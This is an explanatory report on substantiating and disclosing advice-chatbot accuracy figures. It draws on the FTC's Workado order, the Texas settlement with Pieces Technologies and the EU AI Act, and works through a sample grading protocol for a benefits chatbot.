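Few laws require a deployer to test an advice chatbot in a particular way or to publish the result. In the United States, a company that advertises an accuracy figure must be able to support it. From December 2027, the European Union will require the makers of some high-risk systems to declare their accuracy. Neither rule prescribes a method. However, medical researchers have checklists for reporting this kind of test, which a deployer can adapt.

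### Workado's 98 percent

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against false advertising, announced a case against Workado, which had promoted its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text. Workado had told customers that it developed the tool with blog posts and Wikipedia entries, among other material. But the FTC alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, whereas customers submitted marketing text. Even if the 98 percent figure was right for academic writing, it didn't measure the tool's accuracy on the text customers submitted.

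The 53 percent figure is also unclear, because the agency describes it in two ways. In its press release, the agency calls it the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, and an FTC official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". In its analysis, the agency says the model correctly classified around 53 percent of non-academic text *written by AI*. If the analysis is right, 53 percent is the detector's sensitivity, and the detector's accuracy also depends on how often it wrongly flagged human writing. A detector that caught 53 percent of AI text and wrongly flagged 2 percent of human text would be about 75 percent accurate on an equal mix of the two, which is much better than a coin toss but far below 98 percent.

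The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim it makes about how well its detectors work. This means tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness, and Workado must have it each time it repeats the claim, so an old test can't support a figure indefinitely.

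Workado must also keep records of its tests, including:

- the test protocol and the reasons for its methods
- the test data, their sources and the mix of material they contain
- any steps to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons for thinking that the data suit the expected use
- the statistical analysis, including two-by-two tables of right and wrong classifications

It must also keep any evidence that casts doubt on the claim, including customers' complaints. A chatbot deployer with a file like this could answer most of the questions that GOV.UK Chat's 90 percent figure leaves unanswered.

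Workado accepted the order without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC announced that commissioners had voted 3-0 to make it final. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* gives the date as 28 August 2025. It is unclear whether Workado must publish its evidence as well as keep it. The FTC's analysis describes a duty to post a statement about the evidence within a day of making a claim, but the proposed order contains no such provision, and the agency's summary of the final terms doesn't mention one.

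The order binds only Workado and covers only AI detectors. Other companies can use it to see what the FTC considers adequate, but Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard of evidence for claims about AI performance is still developing. A company can also comply by making no accuracy claims.

### Pieces Technologies' 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for drafting summaries of hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the state alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.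 Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) calls the settlement the first over generative AI under a state consumer protection law.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty, and no court ruled on the dispute. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it believed it had "accurately set forth its hallucination rate", and it accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement.

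By the rule of three, Pieces would need about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries without a severe error to support its claim with 95 percent confidence. Checking them at three minutes each would take 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. If reviewers missed some severe errors, they would need to check even more summaries. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to sample from. A rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would mean about 54 severe errors among them.

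Under the five-year 2024 agreement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must disclose what the measure means and how it calculated the result. The definition is essential because the rate depends on which errors the company calls severe. Instead of disclosing the definition and method, Pieces may hire an independent auditor to "assess, measure or substantiate" its products' performance, according to the terms quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* adds that the company must tell customers about its products' known limitations, including the risk that inaccurate output could injure patients.

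Both cases concern companies. A government department that overstates its chatbot's accuracy is more likely to answer to its national auditor or parliament than to a consumer protection agency.

### The EU's accuracy rules

The accuracy rule in the EU's AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence, covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The instructions are for deployers, as the Commission's *Article 13* shows. A ministry that buys a high-risk chatbot would therefore receive the figure, but the people who use the chatbot might never see it.

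Most advice chatbots for the public probably fall outside the rule. The Act classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate whether a person is eligible for essential benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples:

| Chatbot | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Answers a benefits officer's legal questions about a particular applicant | Yes |
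| Gives the officer only facts from the file, such as the applicant's age | No, if the officer must review them |
| Tells visitors to a court's website about procedures and deadlines | No |

The draft doesn't include a benefits chatbot for the public. A chatbot that only explains the general rules is probably not high-risk, like the court chatbot. It is harder to classify one that an authority designs to tell people whether they qualify, because it evaluates eligibility even if an officer later makes the decision. The draft also excludes tax remission from essential benefits, so most tax chatbots are probably not high-risk either.

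Health chatbots can be high-risk for other reasons. The Act lists systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, and it covers AI in certain regulated products, which can include medical devices.

In July 2026, the European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already in use are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Act's transparency duties, which help people recognise that they are dealing with AI, have applied since 2 August 2026. These duties do not require disclosure of how often a chatbot is wrong.

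The delay gives standards bodies time to finish their work. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, these bodies had published only one of the expected standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others appear, companies have little official guidance on what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is or how to measure it.

### What medical researchers have to report

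QUADAS-2 helps readers judge a finished study of a medical test, while STARD lists what researchers should report. The 2015 version has 30 items. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension for artificial intelligence, has 40, including some on the data and on whether a system works equally well for different groups. CHART, also from 2025, is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Its 12 main items cover topics such as the exact model, the prompts and how the researchers judged the answers.

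No one requires the deployer of a tax or benefits chatbot to follow these checklists. They are still useful for finding gaps in an announcement, which typically gives the number of users and one percentage:

| Item often missing | Checklist | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| How the team chose the sample | STARD | Whether the figure applies to other questions |
| How the team counted unclear results | STARD | Whether refusals raised the figure |
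| Confidence interval | STARD | Whether a small rise could be chance |
| What the graders knew | STARD, CHART | Whether they knew whose answers they were marking |
| Model version and test dates | CHART | Whether the figure describes the current chatbot |
| Results for different groups | STARD-AI | Whether some users get worse advice |
| Where to find the protocol | STARD | Whether the team changed its rules after seeing the results |

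Checklists seem to have improved medical reporting, but slowly. In a 2015 paper in the journal *Radiology*, Korevaar and colleagues counted how many of the 25 items on the original 2003 STARD checklist were reported in studies of medical tests. The average was 11.9 items in 2000, 13.6 in 2004 and 15.3 in 2012, so the average study in 2012 still left out almost 10. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, because journals were also tightening their requirements in other ways.

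Full reporting also doesn't make a test sound or prevent misuse of the result, as Doctronic's proposal to Utah showed.

### A protocol for a benefits chatbot

Suppose a public agency runs a chatbot about benefits and wants to publish an accuracy figure for October. It first writes the claim with a blank for the number: "In October, version 3 of the chatbot gave an accurate and complete answer to __ percent of in-scope questions from the public." This fixes the version, the period and the denominator before anyone sees a result. The agency publishes the claim and the rest of the protocol in September.

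The grading rules are part of the protocol. An answer is accurate if it matches the rules in force on the day the question was asked and includes every condition that could change the outcome for the person as described. If the chatbot asks a clarifying question, graders mark the answer it gives at the end of the exchange. A serious error is one that could cost someone their home, a month's benefit or the right to appeal. The graders try the grading rules on 50 answers from September and rewrite any rule they interpret differently from one another.

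In November, software sorts October's questions into four topics and draws from each at random, including questions the chatbot refused. A staff member decides whether each question is in scope without seeing the reply, so the agency can't exclude embarrassing refusals by calling them out of scope. The staff member goes through 1,400 questions to find 1,000 in scope. The agency separately reports how many questions its filters blocked before they reached the log.

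The chatbot answered 889 of the 1,000 questions. Two benefits specialists grade all 889 answers without seeing each other's marks or the chatbot's version number. For each question, they note the main points of a correct answer before reading the chatbot's. Both pass 720 answers, both fail 71, and they disagree on 98. A third specialist settles those 98 and passes 54, which makes 774 accurate answers and 115 inaccurate ones.

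| Topic | Share of in-scope questions | Questions sampled | Accurate | Inaccurate | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income support | 40% | 300 | 246 (82%) | 30 (10%) | 24 (8%) |
| Housing | 30% | 300 | 222 (74%) | 39 (13%) | 39 (13%) |
| Disability | 20% | 200 | 130 (65%) | 36 (18%) | 34 (17%) |
| Families | 10% | 200 | 176 (88%) | 10 (5%) | 14 (7%) |

The agency sampled more family questions than their share of use would justify, so it weights each topic's result by that share:

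0.40 × 82 + 0.30 × 74 + 0.20 × 65 + 0.10 × 88 = 76.8 percent

The same calculation gives 12.0 percent inaccurate and 11.2 percent unanswered. For a weighted figure, the margin of error combines the uncertainty from each topic, where w is the topic's share, p its accuracy and n the number of questions sampled:

margin = 1.96 × √(sum of w² × p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin of error here is 2.7 points, so the interval runs from about 74 to 79 percent. This calculation assumes the topic shares are known exactly, which adds little error if they come from a large log.

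The agency also has an LLM judge mark the same 889 answers:

| | Specialists: accurate | Specialists: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 736 | 46 |
| Judge fails | 38 | 69 |

The judge passed 88 percent of the answers and the specialists 87 percent, but the judge missed 46 of the 115 inaccurate answers, so its specificity is only 60 percent. The agency could have the judge mark the rest of October's answers and correct the result with prediction-powered inference. That would narrow the margin for the accuracy of answers given from 2.3 points to about 2, which hardly justifies the extra complication. The agency decides to publish the specialists' figure and use the judge to look for sudden changes between tests.

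None of the 889 answers contained a serious error, but only about 90 of them were about high-stakes matters such as evictions and appeal deadlines. The agency therefore randomly draws another 600 answers to high-stakes questions, and one specialist checks them for serious errors only and finds one. The 95 percent upper limit on the rate of serious errors in high-stakes answers is then about 4.7 ÷ 600, or 0.8 percent.

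The whole test takes about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing and trying out the grading rules | 30 |
| Checking whether 1,400 questions are in scope, at 1 minute each | 23 |
| Grading 889 answers twice, at 10 minutes each | 296 |
| Settling 98 disagreements, at 15 minutes each | 25 |
| Checking 600 high-stakes answers, at 5 minutes each | 50 |
| Total | 424 |

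The agency can then publish this disclosure:

> In October, version 3 of the chatbot gave an accurate and complete answer to 77 percent of in-scope questions from the public (95 percent interval: 74 to 79), an inaccurate or incomplete answer to 12 percent, and no answer to 11 percent. Two benefits specialists independently graded its answers to a random sample of 1,000 questions, and a third settled their disagreements. The share of questions answered accurately ranged from 65 percent on disability benefits to 88 percent on family benefits. In a separate check of 600 answers to high-stakes questions, a specialist found one serious error, so the true rate could be as high as 0.8 percent.

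The agency could have reported 86 percent from the same data by leaving out unanswered questions, or 92 percent by also ignoring the topic weights and accepting any answer that either of the first two specialists passed. Both figures would be correct under their own definitions, but readers could not have calculated the 77 percent figure from them.

### Cost, privacy and gaming

A small charity can't spare 424 hours. It could draw 200 in-scope questions at random and have one specialist grade the answers, which would take about 30 hours and give a margin of error of about 6 points. A second specialist could regrade 50 of the answers in another 8 hours to show how much the grades depend on who assigns them. For a large body such as the Canada Revenue Agency, the full protocol would take a tiny fraction of the time it already spends reviewing phone calls.

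Privacy is harder to deal with, because people tell a benefits chatbot about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and few expect a stranger to read their messages. Software can remove names and addresses before grading, but it may also remove a date of birth that determines whether someone can claim a pension. The agency can limit access to a few specialists, delete the sample after a fixed period and publish only counts.

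The agency could instead sample only users who agree to let people read their questions, but this may distort the result. If half of those asking about disability benefits refused and everyone else agreed, a simple random sample of the remaining questions would put accuracy at about 78 percent instead of 77. Weighting the results by topic would correct this only if the people who refused and the people who agreed had asked equally difficult questions. The agency should therefore publish the refusal rate for each topic.

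A deployer can also manipulate a sound protocol. It might test in a quiet month, run the test three times and publish the best result, or have staff improve the chatbot's answers during the test period. Publishing the dates and rules in advance makes the first two harder, provided the deployer also commits to publishing every result. Drawing new questions each time prevents developers from tuning the chatbot to a known list. None of this helps if the deployer publishes nothing. That is legal in most cases, and it may appeal to a deployer whose properly measured figure is 77 percent when its competitors advertise 95.

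### What an outside auditor can add

An auditor can choose the test month without warning and draw the sample itself. It can also check the agency's grading by having its own specialists regrade 100 randomly chosen answers that the agency's specialists passed, which takes about 17 hours. If 5 of those answers are wrong, the published 77 percent should be about 73. The 5 percent error rate has an interval of roughly 2 to 11 percent, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from 68 to 75 percent, before allowing for the original margin. The auditor should also regrade some of the failed answers, because the agency's specialists may have been too strict.

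Auditors have weaknesses too. A firm that the deployer pays may hope for more work from it, and a firm that only checks the deployer's arithmetic won't notice if the grader was lenient. A public auditor is more independent but may have little time for one chatbot, as Canada's did when it asked Charlie six questions.

An audit also can't replace disclosure. The Texas settlement lets Pieces choose between the two, so a hospital might learn that an auditor supports a rate of 1 in 100,000 without learning which errors count as severe. A disability charity deciding whether to recommend the invented chatbot needs the 65 percent figure for its own topic, which an auditor's approval of the 77 percent figure would not provide.
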